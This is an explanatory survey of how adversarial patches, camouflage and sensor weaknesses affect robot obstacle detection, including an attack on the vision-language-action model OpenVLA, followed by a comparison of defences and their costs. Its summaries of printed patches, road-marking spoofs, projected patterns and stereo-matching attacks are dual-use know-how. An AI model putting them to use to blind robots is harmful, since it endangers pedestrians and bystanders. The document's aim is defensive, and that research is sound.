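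Vision-language-action models take a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the bottle in the pot", and output movements. Most patch tests on these models involve robot arms. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) printed an 18-centimetre square patch and placed it in the workspace of a real arm running the public model OpenVLA. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. The researchers computed the patch from only the beginning of a task, and it kept working as the arm continued the task.

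A printed pattern in front of a real camera produced these large effects. But the camera was fixed above the table and the team kept the patch roughly facing it, so the patch looked nearly the same in every frame. These conditions are close to ideal for a lasting effect, whereas a poster's appearance would change as a robot drove past it. The trials also compared the patch only with no patch, so they do not show how much of the effect came from the computed pattern and how much from the distraction of a new object on the table.

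Other results suggest that simulation overstates the effect. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one attack reduced OpenVLA's task success rate to 0% on a simulated arm. According to its summary of the paper that introduced this attack, the attack caused task failure rates of up to 100% in simulation but succeeded in just over 43% of real trials.

Keeping these models secret may protect them less than it protects cars. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) tested a single reusable patch on five robot control networks and found that it also disrupted networks the attacker had not used to compute it. The attacker places the patch near the object they want the arm to mishandle. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) also describes a single patch intended to work across viewpoints and scenes.

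None of these percentages is a collision rate, because an arm can fail at its task by dropping a bottle without hitting anyone. They matter for mobile robots because the same kind of model could steer wheels. A robot that went straight from image to movement would have no separate map of obstacles, and no tracks to keep a record of an object while the camera system misses it, unless its maker added them. Without them, the model's wrong output would go directly to the motors, and only an independent check, such as a distance sensor with its own connection to the brakes, could still stop the robot.

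## Do depth cameras, lidar and ultrasound catch what a colour camera misses?

Sensors that send out their own light or sound and time the echo usually detect obstacles that a colour camera misses. A laser pulse returns sooner from a grey pushchair than from the grey wall behind it, and a pattern printed on the hood does not change the timing. Systems that calculate distance from ordinary camera images give less protection, because colours and patterns can distort the calculation too. Most sensors that use light fail to detect clean glass, but ultrasound can detect it because glass reflects sound well.

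### Distance from a single image

A depth network estimates a distance for every pixel of a single image, whereas the floor formula described earlier gives distances only where a network has found floor. According to Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks*, one image does not contain enough physical information to determine distance. A small object nearby can look the same as a large one far away, so the network relies on cues it learned in training, such as colour, shadows and an object's vertical position in the image.

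Camouflage remains a problem for networks that estimate distance from a single colour image. If the edge between a pushchair's grey hood and a grey wall is too faint, the network may give the hood the wall's distance. Developers build the newest networks by further training foundation models on images with measured distances. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) describes the aim as reliable estimates in unfamiliar scenes and with unfamiliar cameras. That should help with unusual pushchairs, but these networks still infer distance from appearance.

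Adversarial patches can fool networks that estimate depth from a single camera image. In *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues digitally placed a patched pedestrian 7 metres from the camera in 100 street scenes. The average distance error was 10 to 14 metres on three networks, so the person appeared roughly 17 to 21 metres away. The team then put a printed patch on a real car and filmed it on three drives. The average error rose from 0.64 to 7.77 metres, and a detector that used the estimated distances found the car in 5.16% of frames, down from 90.70%. The attackers knew the depth network, and the comparison was with a car that had no sticker.

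An attacker may be able to make an obstacle look farther away without touching it. In *Beware of Road Markings*, Liu, Wu and colleagues found that eight depth networks relied heavily on the road surface just in front of an obstacle. They computed patches that looked like road markings and digitally placed them there. On average, an obstacle 12 metres away then appeared to be 30 metres away, though two very vulnerable networks raised that average. For half of the networks, the obstacle appeared less than 24 metres away, and for Depth Anything, a widely used recent model, it appeared about 18 metres away.

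The physical test used a printed road and toy cars at a scale of about 1:50. Patches made for one network had almost no effect on others, even with three techniques meant to improve transfer. Liu and colleagues do not know whether networks trained for other settings depend on the ground in the same way, so the result may not apply to pavements.

Projected light can have a similar effect. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) shone coloured patterns onto a locker in a one-twelfth-scale model room. With the best pattern, Depth Anything v2 placed most of the locker at the distance of the wall behind it, and only 31% of the original difference in depth remained. The team did not need to know the network's internals, but their program tried about 54,000 patterns on a motionless scene.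 Sunlight is unlikely to produce such a pattern by chance.

Ordinary street art can also mislead depth networks. *The 3D Mirage* (2025) collected 468 photographs of flat pictures that look three-dimensional, about 40% of them on pedestrian walkways. A chalk drawing of a pit would probably make a robot stop needlessly, which is safer than failing to detect a pushchair.

### Two cameras and repeating patterns

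A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one does, and the shift in pixels is called the disparity. The distance follows from

depth = focal length × baseline / disparity

In a stereo camera with a focal length of 700 pixels and a baseline (the distance between the lenses) of 10 centimetres, a pushchair 2 metres away has a disparity, or shift between the two images, of 700 × 0.1 / 2 = 35 pixels. A wall 2 metres behind the pushchair has a disparity of 17.5 pixels. This difference can make the two surfaces easy to separate even when their average colour is the same, as long as the program can match small details such as creases and seams.

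Depth error grows with the square of the distance, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). A one-pixel error changes the measured distance by about 6 centimetres at 2 metres, but by about 1.5 metres at 10 metres.

Plain surfaces give stereo cameras nothing to match between two images, and *Sensors for Mobile Robots* (2022) reports that stereo systems usually give no distance for them. A pushchair's smooth grey hood could therefore leave a hole in the depth image. If the robot's software treats missing data as open space, it misses the pushchair. Newer neural networks fill in such holes. On a drone with carefully calibrated cameras, the network in *Omni-IGN* (2026) separated even largely plain cylinders from the background.

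Repeating patterns cause the opposite problem, because the program finds several matches that look equally good. Suppose that the hood has stripes that repeat every 4.3 centimetres, or 15 pixels at 2 metres. The correct disparity is 35 pixels, but the stripes also line up at 20 pixels, which gives

depth = 700 × 0.1 / 20 = 3.5 metres

The program places the pushchair 1.5 metres too far away. As the robot moves closer, the stripes and the disparity grow in the same proportion, so the measured distance stays 1.75 times the true one as long as the program makes the same wrong match. The robot from the braking example, which needs 1.2 metres to stop, would start braking only 69 centimetres from the pushchair and hit it at 1.24 m/s.

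A good program avoids many of these errors by also comparing the ends of the pattern and its surroundings. In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) placed a simple repeating pattern 7 metres from the camera, and a modern stereo network estimated its distance as 7.1 metres. When they added gaps between the repeated tiles in both directions, the estimate rose to 14.1 metres. They then used a program to design both the tiles and the gaps, and the printed result also misled an Intel RealSense, a commercial depth camera. Their standard patch measured 0.89 by 1.26 metres, much larger than a pushchair's hood.

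Older matching programs were more vulnerable. On one mobile robot, a classical stereo method failed on ground with a repetitive texture (*Fast, Accurate Thin-Structure Obstacle Detection for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, 2017). *A Stereo Algorithm for Thin Obstacles and Reflective Objects* (2019) reduced such errors by comparing the images at three resolutions, so that each match took in more of the surroundings. This can blur away thin objects such as frame tubes, so the method searched for those separately.

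Modern stereo networks also learn what scenes usually look like, so they are vulnerable to some of the same illusions as single-image networks. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of network on flat pictures that look three-dimensional, and the pictures misled both. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a camouflage texture that attackers can compute to make a stereo network merge an object with its background.

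### Sensors that supply their own signal

Active stereo cameras project a pattern of infrared dots, which gives plain surfaces some detail to match. Time-of-flight cameras and lidar instead measure how long light takes to return:

distance = speed of the signal × time / 2

Lidar and time-of-flight depth cameras measure distance by timing reflected infrared light, which takes about 13 billionths of a second to reach an object 2 metres away and return. The object's visible colour hardly matters, but its surface must reflect enough infrared light, and some black fabrics reflect little. These sensors can miss an object that lies almost flush with the surface behind it, much as a colour camera can miss a camouflaged one, but a pushchair on open pavement is clearly separated in depth from its background.

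Bright sunlight can prevent a time-of-flight camera from detecting its own reflected light. ifm, which makes these cameras, lists sunlight, dust and highly reflective surfaces as sources of false obstacles. Lidar makers deal with dust by ignoring a point until it appears in several rotations of the scanner. At 10 rotations per second, waiting for two more rotations takes 0.2 seconds, during which a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 30 centimetres.

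Lidar can also miss thin objects between its beams. Two beams separated by 0.4 degrees are 3.5 centimetres apart at 5 metres, so a 2-centimetre frame tube could fall between them. At 2 metres the gap is 1.4 centimetres, so at least one beam would hit the tube. A scanner that measures at a single height has a larger blind area. It may detect the wheels but miss a footrest that sticks out above them.

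Radar uses radio waves and works in the dark and in fog. It often has trouble with plastics, according to *Saranga* (Velmurugan, Brush and colleagues, 2026). A metal pushchair frame should be easier to detect than a plastic one.

Ultrasound sensors time the echoes of sounds too high for people to hear. Velmurugan and colleagues tested them on a small drone with no other obstacle sensor. The drone crossed a dark room without a collision in all 20 trials, and succeeded in 18 of 20 trials in a room where fog limited cameras to less than 75 centimetres. With thin poles as obstacles, it succeeded in 17 of 21 trials. A wheeled robot has no propeller noise to interfere with its sensors, but it may meet soft blankets and fabric, which return weaker echoes than poles and boxes do.

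The drone's sensors measured distances of up to 1.66 metres. That is just enough for a robot that needs 1.2 metres to stop, but far too little for one that moves at 3 m/s and needs 3.9 metres.

### Why sound detects glass

A clean pane of glass lets most light through and reflects the rest like a mirror. Unless a lidar or depth camera faces the pane squarely, the reflection misses the sensor, which then measures the distance to the wall behind the glass or receives nothing. Glass reflects nearly all sound, however, because it is much denser and stiffer than air.

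Velmurugan and colleagues tested an even harder material, transparent plastic film about 0.02 millimetres thick, which radar did not detect. Their drone avoided walls of this film in 17 of 22 trials. *Smart Guiding Glasses for Visually Impaired People in Indoor Environment* (2017) found a similar advantage with a wearable device. With only a depth camera, the device's obstacle avoidance was 98.93% accurate for frosted glass but very poor for clear glass. Adding ultrasound improved obstacle avoidance considerably.

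*Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (Hopkins, Murali and colleagues, University of Pennsylvania, 2025) describes a 280-gram drone that combines ultrasound with a time-of-flight camera. Where the camera's light hits a glass pane squarely, the camera records a small bright spot at the correct distance, surrounded by an empty area. The program finds the spot and fills the empty area with that distance, so the pane appears in the map as a solid surface.

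Objects behind the glass can hide the spot, because the camera measures them through the pane. The ultrasound sensor measures the distance to the glass itself, so the program can delete everything farther away. In a head-on approach with objects behind the pane, this raised the mIoU from 40.4% to 74.7%. At an angle of only 5 degrees, the mIoU rose from 36.6% to 41.8%, and the share of the glass that the program found did not change.

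The method also failed where stickers blocked the spot or an object stood within 10 centimetres behind the glass. It normally ran twice a second to leave computing power for flying, and a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 75 centimetres between those updates. It can run ten times a second with a processor core to itself.

A robot that only needs to stop for a glass pane has an easier task than one that must map the whole pane. In the news report on the Chicago crashes that GRASP Lab reposted, Hopkins explained that an ultrasound sensor gives little detail but can detect that something is in front of the robot. However, a tilted pane can also reflect sound away from the sensor. *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass* (2025) considers no contactless sensor perfectly accurate and has a drone gently touch suspected panes, a method that would be unsuitable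 for obstacles such as pushchairs.

### When depth helps a network, and when it harms

Many robots feed colour and depth into one network. In *Unreached Potentials of RGB-D Segmentation*, Benschop (2024) tested such networks on photographs of rooms. One of them, DFormer, reached an mIoU of 47.36% with depth and 44.16% without. When Benschop shrank all depth values to a tenth of their range, the score fell to 37.47%, below the score for colour alone. A badly calibrated sensor could cause a smaller version of this artificial change. Depth also made whiteboards harder to recognise, perhaps because they hang almost flush with the wall.

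Benschop's results for darkness matter more for a robot. In simulated scenes at 20% of normal brightness, all the networks that combined colour and depth did worse than a network that used only depth. The depth data were as good as before, but the dark colour images made the combined networks less accurate. A robot with a working depth sensor can therefore still miss an obstacle if its network combines the two signals badly.

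Keeping depth and colour separate for longer can help. Combined networks trained with a white background scored 92% on white backgrounds but 77% on coloured and 80% on textured ones. Benschop then used one network to separate objects from the background by depth alone, and another to identify them from colour. This version scored about 90% on all three types of background. A robot needs a similar first step for a camouflaged pushchair, so that it finds the object before trying to recognise it.

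Depth is less likely to help with glass. In *RGB versus Early-Fusion RGB-D Glass Segmentation*, Amasiatu and Ameen trained one network on colour images and an otherwise identical one on colour plus raw depth. The colour network found 83.8% of glass pixels in the test images, and the combined one found 80.8%. On a wheeled Pioneer robot, the colour network triggered a stop in all five approaches to glass, and the combined one did so in three of five. The two failures came from single runs at stricter settings, so this is weak evidence that colour is better. In both, a separate rule that stopped the robot at a set distance prevented contact.

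### Sensors that fail together

A second sensor helps most when it detects the obstacles that the first one misses. Suppose that 1% of the obstacles a robot meets are clean glass, which its camera and lidar both miss. Of the other obstacles, the camera misses 5% and the lidar misses 2%, independently. The table shows the effect of adding a third sensor.

| Sensors | Obstacles missed by all of them |
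|---|---|
| Camera and lidar | 1.1% |
| Camera, lidar and a depth camera that misses all clean glass and 2% of the rest | 1.0% |
| Camera, lidar and an ultrasound sensor that misses 25% of everything | 0.3% |

The ultrasound sensor is far less accurate than the depth camera, but it catches almost three quarters of the obstacles still missed, because glass isn't especially hard for it to detect. For a camouflaged pushchair, lidar already provides similar independence from the colour camera. A stereo pair is less independent, since darkness, glare or a dirty cover can affect both its lenses and the colour image at once.

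The miss rate also depends on how the software combines the sensors. Without the glass, a robot that stops when either the camera or the lidar reports an obstacle misses 0.1% of obstacles. If the software requires both to agree, the robot misses 6.9%, more than with the camera alone. Developers may still be tempted to require agreement because it greatly reduces false alarms.

Researchers working on driverless cars have also designed objects to mislead a camera and lidar at the same time. An attacker may therefore be able to defeat both sensors, even though they would rarely fail together by chance.

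### Camera-led designs and separate distance sensors

Cameras are cheap and can detect a person well beyond the reach of a small ultrasound sensor. They also supply the detail needed to tell a pushchair from a parcel, which helps the robot predict whether the object will move. Cheng and colleagues note that software can now use depth estimated from camera images for tasks that once needed expensive lidar. Power use also matters for small robots, and Velmurugan and colleagues put the consumption of lidar and radar at tens of watts, compared with 1.2 milliwatts for their ultrasound sensors.

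The argument for a separate distance sensor is that it can detect an obstacle without recognising it. A rule that stops the robot when something solid is within braking distance works for a pushchair in any colour or pattern, including designs missing from the training data. The main drawback is needless stops, and ifm, which sells to warehouses, considers false obstacles almost as much of a problem as missed ones.

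A slow delivery robot can, at modest cost, use cameras for planning and a separate short-range sensor to stop before hitting an obstacle. A faster robot needs that sensor to reach several metres, so lidar or radar suits it better.

Delivery companies equip their robots with different sensors. Starship lists twelve cameras, ultrasonic sensors and radar. Coco's robots have cameras and laser sensors, both of which use light, and one of the robots hit a glass bus shelter in Chicago. Serve describes several cameras and three other sensors whose types it doesn't name. On paper, Starship's set is the best suited to detecting glass because it includes ultrasound. It is unclear from these lists whether a distance sensor can stop the robot by itself when the cameras report open pavement.

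## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

No software defence in current research reliably handles both patches and camouflage. Against patches, an alarm for unusually strong signals inside the network needs the least computation. Certified masking is the strongest defence and comes with a proof, but it takes seconds per image and protects small objects poorly. Camouflage leaves no suspicious pattern to detect, so robot makers have to rely on better training, movement between frames and caution, which causes needless stops. Extra distance sensors help against both problems, but many robots still depend on cameras beyond those sensors' range.

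A defence that stops known patches may fail against an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, found that simple white-box attacks easily broke most defences of the time, which altered the image before the network processed it. A test without adaptive attacks shows only how well a defence works against attackers who do not account for it.

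### An alarm for unusually strong signals

Rossolini and colleagues built a detector for segmentation networks around the unusually strong internal signals that effective patches cause. For each image, the program takes these steps:

1. It runs the network as usual and copies the values from the first layer where the network's parallel branches join.
2. At each position in that layer, it keeps only the largest value, ignoring plus and minus signs.
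3. It subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, both measured beforehand on 1,000 clean street images.
4. It discards every result below the 99.9th percentile for clean images.
5. It adds up the remaining results and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold.

On Cityscapes images, some thresholds separated every patched image from every clean one for the network BiSeNet. The detector also added little delay, whereas HyperNeuron, an older detector based on the same symptom, lengthened the running time by 20% for ICNet and 50% for BiSeNet. The new detector is faster because step 2 removes most of the numbers and engineers compute step 4's cut-off in advance.

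The team then attacked its own detector with patches designed both to cause wrong labels and to keep the internal values normal, varying the weight of each aim. On ICNet, the detector caught the patches that put at least 80% of the weight on causing errors, with no false alarms on clean images. It did not reliably catch the others, but the best-hidden patches were nearly harmless.

This is encouraging, but the team measured damage by the average score over all classes, which hardly changes when the model misses a single pushchair. The test therefore doesn't show whether a patch could hide one small object without triggering the alarm.

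Printing weakens both a patch's internal signal and its effect on the labels. For the street test with the printed poster, the team lowered the detector's threshold until 1% of clean images caused false alarms. The detector caught the poster in two frames near the end of the approach but missed it in the earlier frames, including one in which the poster had caused wrong labels in several areas.

At 10 frames per second, a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm every 10 seconds on average. If the robot waited for three alarms in a row, and false alarms were independent, it would stop needlessly about once in 28 hours of driving. Needless stops would be more frequent in practice, because an object that triggers a false alarm, such as an unusual shop sign, stays in view for many frames. Waiting for two more frames also uses up some of the robot's braking distance.

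The alarm doesn't reveal what the patch has hidden, so the robot has to slow down or stop. An attacker could therefore stop robots with a poster designed to trigger the alarm.

The evidence for a newer detector aimed at robots is much weaker. In *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026) trained a small classifier on top of two existing networks to tell attacked images from clean ones. The attacks were faint noise over the whole image, not patches. In the first ten rounds of training, the classifier's validation accuracy ranged from 0.7 to 1.0 with the smaller network and from 0.3 to 0.7 with the larger. Such large swings suggest that the validation set was very small. The team reported no false-alarm rate and no test against an adaptive attack.

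### Finding the patch and painting it out

A program can try to repair the image instead of only raising an alarm. It looks for the patch, covers it or fills it in from its surroundings, and runs the network on the repaired image. If this works, the robot can keep moving.

*RECLAIM*, a defence by Zhu and colleagues, finds and edits suspicious regions in a robot arm's camera images. It looks for regions that hold the control network's attention from step to step, ignoring the arm and gripper, whose positions it can calculate. It then tries nine edits on each region, including greying, blurring and filling it in. It favours edits that draw the network's attention away from the region and make the network more certain of its next movement. It normally keeps the chosen edit for 20 steps before searching again.

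In simulation, patches cut the success rate of the control network OpenVLA from 68.75% to 0%, and the defence raised it to 52.92%. With the defence, the arm succeeded in 38% to 55% of runs against three other kinds of patch. The defence helped another control network, NORA, much less, raising its success rate under attack from 37.08% to 40.12%.

The defence roughly doubled the average time per step, from 265 to 549 milliseconds. Most steps were no slower, but each full search took 5.9 seconds. An arm at a table can wait that long, but a delivery robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel almost 9 metres in that time. When there was no patch, the defence reduced successful runs on long tasks from 10 to 6 out of 20. Zhu and colleagues computed all the patches in advance and reported no attack designed to defeat the defence.

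Choosing the wrong region can do more harm than searching slowly. When the team greyed out every suspicious region without comparing edits, the arm succeeded in only 7.08% of attacked runs. For a mobile robot, the greatest danger is that a correct repair removes the obstacle from the image. If a patch covers the hood of a pushchair and the program fills that area from its surroundings, it may paint pavement over the hood. A robot that uses this defence should therefore mark every repaired area as occupied until another view shows it is clear.

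*DisPatch* (2025) describes a method that regenerates the image with a diffusion model, a network that builds pictures by removing noise step by step. The evaluation used patches that hide people from three detectors and included adaptive attacks. Regeneration could even improve detection, because it made images more like the photos on which both the diffusion model and the detectors had been trained. The same effect could make rare objects harder to detect, since a diffusion model trained on few pushchairs might redraw one as something more common.

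Large patterns are especially hard for these methods to handle. The printed shirt and trousers described earlier still worked against all nine defences researchers tried. If a pattern covers most of a person, removing it leaves little for the detector to find.

### Training on patched images

In adversarial training, engineers attack the network while they train it. For each batch of images, the program computes a patch that misleads the current network, pastes it into the images, and adjusts the network's weights *w* to produce the correct labels anyway. In the notation of the earlier patch formula, the aim is

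*w*\* = argmin over *w* of E over *x* of [ max over *p* of *L*( *f_w*( *A*(*p*, *x*) ), *y* ) ]

The inner part finds the most damaging patch *p*, and the outer part finds the weights that do best against it. The finished network is the same size as before, so the robot needs no extra computing at run time. Training, however, takes about 21 times as much computing if the program takes 20 steps to compute each patch and each step needs about as much computing as a normal training step.

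*PBCAT* (2025) applies patch-based training to object detectors. Zhu and colleagues describe another team's version for robot arms. That team retrained the image-processing part of the control network so that it gave similar internal results for clean and attacked images.

Adversarial training does not guarantee protection. A network trained against small square patches may still fail against patterned clothing, and it gives no warning when it does. The method is most useful when the attacker's options are limited, for example to stickers of a known size.

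### Certified masking

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change certain outputs. The proof also covers adaptive attacks, because it holds whatever the patch looks like.

Suppose that a picture is divided into six columns, the patch is two columns wide, and the defence masks up to three columns at a time. The defence makes three copies of the picture, hiding columns 1–3 in the first, 3–5 in the second and 5–6 in the third. The patch has five possible positions, and each is completely hidden in one of the copies. The first copy hides a patch in columns 1–2 or 2–3, the second hides one in 3–4 or 4–5, and the third hides one in 5–6.

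The next table shows the brightness in one row of the grid, with a patch in columns 3 and 4.

| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Patched | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Clean, columns 3–5 masked | 0.5 | 0.5 | hidden | hidden | hidden | 0.5 |
| Patched, columns 3–5 masked | 0.5 | 0.5 | hidden | hidden | hidden | 0.5 |

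The last two rows are identical, so the network must give the same output for both, whatever colours the attacker chose. The defence does not identify which copy hides the patch, but one of them does.

Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) were the first to apply this to segmentation, in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*. Their method, Demasked Smoothing, uses a second network to fill in the hidden columns so that any ordinary segmentation network can label the copies. The method offers two kinds of guarantee.

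The weaker guarantee is detection. The program labels the unmasked picture and all the masked copies, and raises an alarm at every pixel where the labels disagree. If all the labels for a pixel agree on the clean picture, a patch that changes that pixel's label will trigger the alarm, because the copy that hides the patch still gives the old label.

The stronger guarantee is recovery, which restores the correct label by a vote among the copies. Each copy now shows only a few narrow columns of the picture, and a patch can touch the visible parts of at most two copies. If there are five copies and all agree on the clean picture, a patch can change at most two votes, so the original label still wins by at least three to two.

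Yatsura and colleagues tested both on ADE20K, a collection of photographs labelled in 150 classes, with a transformer called BEiT-B.

| Guarantee | Largest patch, as share of image | mIoU on clean images | Pixels both correct and guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.1% | – |
| Detection | 1% | 53.1% | 63.6% |
| Recovery | 0.5% | 24.9% | 46.2% |

Recovery more than halves the network's score on clean images because each copy shows so little of the scene. Detection leaves the labels unchanged, but on clean images it falsely flags about 20% of correctly labelled pixels, so a robot that treated every flagged pixel as an obstacle would hardly move. Checking the 2,000 test images for detection took about 2 hours on five graphics processors, or roughly 18 seconds per image on one.

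The guarantees are weakest for small objects. Detection guaranteed 57.3% of the pixels of large classes such as road and building, but only 32.6% on average over all classes. Recovery guaranteed 41.3% and 13.0%, respectively. Yatsura and colleagues point out that a patch can cover a small object completely, so that even a person could not label it correctly.

The size limit is also a problem for a moving robot, because a sticker fills more of the image as the robot approaches. With the camera from the earlier sticker example, a 30 cm sticker covers more than 0.5% of the image within about 3.1 metres and more than 1% within about 2.2 metres. The robot that needs 1.2 metres to stop would lose both guarantees before it had to brake. Engineers can certify the defence against larger patches, but then each mask hides more of the scene.

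### What newer certified methods achieve

Most progress since then has been in classification, where the network names one object per picture. PatchCleanser, an earlier method, masks each picture twice, so with 36 masks it may have to run the network on up to 1,296 combinations. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) needs only one round of masking because it arranges the masks so that every possible patch is covered by a chosen number of them. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square. CertMask's guaranteed accuracy was up to 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's, and it lost almost no accuracy on clean images.

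Earlier masking methods could certify a clean picture, but never one in which a patch had already changed the network's output. A robot in service cannot determine whether the current frame is clean, so it needs certification that also covers successful attacks. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by applying up to four masks at once and using different tests for clean and patched pictures.

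The table shows results on 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photographs with patches 16 pixels wide (0.5% of the picture). PatchCURE is an earlier masking method. VOT-CrossCert combines votes over partial views of the picture.

| Method | Accuracy on clean pictures | Guaranteed for clean pictures | Guaranteed even once a patch is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOT-CrossCert | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
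| MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |

With patches 32 pixels wide, the last figure for *MRCert* drops to 15.6%. Certifying the 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per picture. That is too slow for a robot that processes 10 frames per second, each larger than these pictures.

Two other methods come closer to a robot's needs. ObjectSeeker protects object detectors against patches that hide objects, without knowing a patch's shape, size or position in advance. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), it lowers performance on clean images by only about 1%. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and Mamalet, 2025) achieved certified segmentation of Cityscapes images in real time, using networks that limit how much the output can change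 when the input changes. The guarantee covers small changes over the whole image, and a high-contrast patch would usually be too large a change.

### Two different networks instead of one

In the spatial-robustness benchmark, transformers kept more of their accuracy under noise, while convolutional networks generally did better under attack. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues therefore combined one of each. For every pixel, they took a weighted average of the two networks' probabilities:

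combined = γ × first network + (1 − γ) × second network

The weighting can determine whether the system detects an obstacle. Suppose a patch makes the transformer give a pushchair pixel a 10% chance of being an obstacle, while the convolutional network gives it 80%. If the convolutional network has 60% of the weight, the combined figure is 52% and the pixel counts as an obstacle. If it has 40%, the combined figure is 38% and the system misses the pushchair.

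The team attacked the combined network directly, so this was an adaptive test. With γ at 0.4, the combination kept most of the convolutional network's resistance to attack and much of the transformer's resistance to noise, especially when the convolutional network was a DeepLab model. Accuracy on clean images did not fall and sometimes rose slightly. The paper's formula and discussion are inconsistent about which network γ favours, so anyone who copies the method should test the weights again.

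The result suggests that two networks may resist printed patches better than one, but it does not establish this, because the benchmark's attack uses faint changes rather than a printed pattern. The robot also has to run both networks on every frame. A more cautious rule would stop the robot if either network detected an obstacle. This would catch the pushchair at any weighting, but the robot would also stop for false alarms from either network.

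### Training and motion against camouflage

None of the patch detectors helps much with a grey pushchair in front of grey concrete. The pushchair produces weak signals inside the network, so a detector that flags strong signals misses it. If the network labels the pushchair as pavement in the original picture and in every masked copy, certified masking even certifies the pixels as pavement, because all the labels match. The certificate guarantees only that a patch cannot change the label, which may still be wrong.

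More varied training images are the most direct remedy. Engineers can photograph pushchairs from a robot's height at dusk, or paste cut-out pushchairs into scenes where the paving matches the fabric. Pasting takes little manual work, since the correct outline of each pasted object is already known. The main risk is that it leaves a faint artificial edge, which the network learns to detect instead of the pushchair. Real photographs avoid this, but outlining well-hidden objects by hand is slow.

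Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues suggest that future work try Cutout, which hides random squares of the training images, and CutMix, which replaces such squares with pieces of other images. Developers rarely use either for segmenting complex scenes. Both should make a network less dependent on any single part of an object, which could help when a railing or a patch disrupts one part of a pushchair.

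Motion can reveal an obstacle without relying on colour contrast between the object and the ground. In the earlier example, a point on a pushchair's seat, 25 centimetres above the ground and 2 metres away, appeared at the same place in the picture as pavement 4 metres away. With a level camera half a metre above the ground and a focal length of 711 pixels, that place is 89 pixels below the centre line. After the robot rolls forward half a metre, which takes a third of a second at 1.5 m/s, that pavement would appear 102 pixels below the line, but the seat appears 119 pixels below it. The 17-pixel difference shows that the point is not on the ground.

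This check works for a parked pushchair and needs no training images of pushchairs. But it needs some visible detail, such as a seam or a crease, that the program can follow from frame to frame. It also needs a steady camera or an accurate measurement of its tilt, because a tilt of one degree shifts the picture by about 12 pixels.

Uncertainty estimates offer limited help because a network can assign nearly as high a pavement probability to a camouflaged canopy as to real pavement. If the program in the earlier brightness example flags every pixel with less than a 90% probability of being pavement, it flags 63% of the canopy but also 37% of the real pavement. Better features would separate the two more clearly, but they would also make the network less likely to miss the canopy in the first place.

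### What caution costs per kilometre

A robot can treat all ground as blocked unless the software recognises it as free. This rule needs no list of obstacles, and its downside depends on how different a hidden object looks from the ground.

Suppose the robot makes one decision per metre of pavement, or 1,000 per kilometre, and its errors are independent. The first column of the table gives the difference between object and pavement, in standard deviations, after the software combines all its cues. The dark canopy, averaged over 400 pixels of textured fabric, was 1.3 standard deviations from the pavement.

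| Difference from pavement | Needless stops per km if the rule catches 90% of such objects | Needless stops per km if it catches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 479 | 840 |
| 3 | 43 | 250 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 47 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 3.8 |

For the best-camouflaged objects, the rule makes the robot useless. At a difference of 4, the rule is practical with a 90% target. If each stop lasts 10 seconds, 3.3 stops add about half a minute to a kilometre that takes 11 minutes. Raising the target to 99% adds almost 8 minutes. Better training and motion cues increase the difference, so the robot stops less often for the same target, as the lower rows of the table show.

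Errors on real pavements cluster at puddles, drain covers and sharp shadows, so the number of stops would vary from street to street. Needless stops can also be dangerous, for example in the middle of a crossing. After enough complaints, an operator may be tempted to loosen the rule and give up the protection.

A robot loses much less time by slowing down than by stopping. If it drops from 1.5 to 0.75 m/s for 2 metres whenever it is unsure, it loses 1.3 seconds each time. At 43 false alarms per kilometre, it loses about a minute per kilometre, compared with 7 minutes for 10-second stops. The lower speed also gives the software more frames and a closer view before it has to decide.

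### Which defences address both problems

Motion checks and cautious rules are the only software defences here that could plausibly help with both problems. A patch changes a pushchair's colours but not its height above the ground, and the patch's bold pattern gives the program more detail to track. Motion checks are not complete protection, since Rossolini and colleagues cite earlier work that used physical patterns to attack networks that estimate motion. Cautious rules help against a patch only if the network's confidence is low or its label is something other than free ground, so they fail if the patch makes the network output "pavement" with high confidence.

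| Defence | Patches | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for strong signals | Catches strong patches | No |
| Finding and repairing the patch | Partly, but slow and may erase the obstacle | No |
| Training on patched images | Patches similar to those in training | No |
| Certified masking | Proof up to a stated size | No, and may certify a miss |
| Two different networks | Promising, without a printed test | Untested |
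| Training on camouflaged objects | No | Partly |
| Motion between frames | Probably | Partly, if the surface has detail |
| Treating unrecognised ground as blocked | Only if the network is unsure | Yes, at the cost of needless stops |

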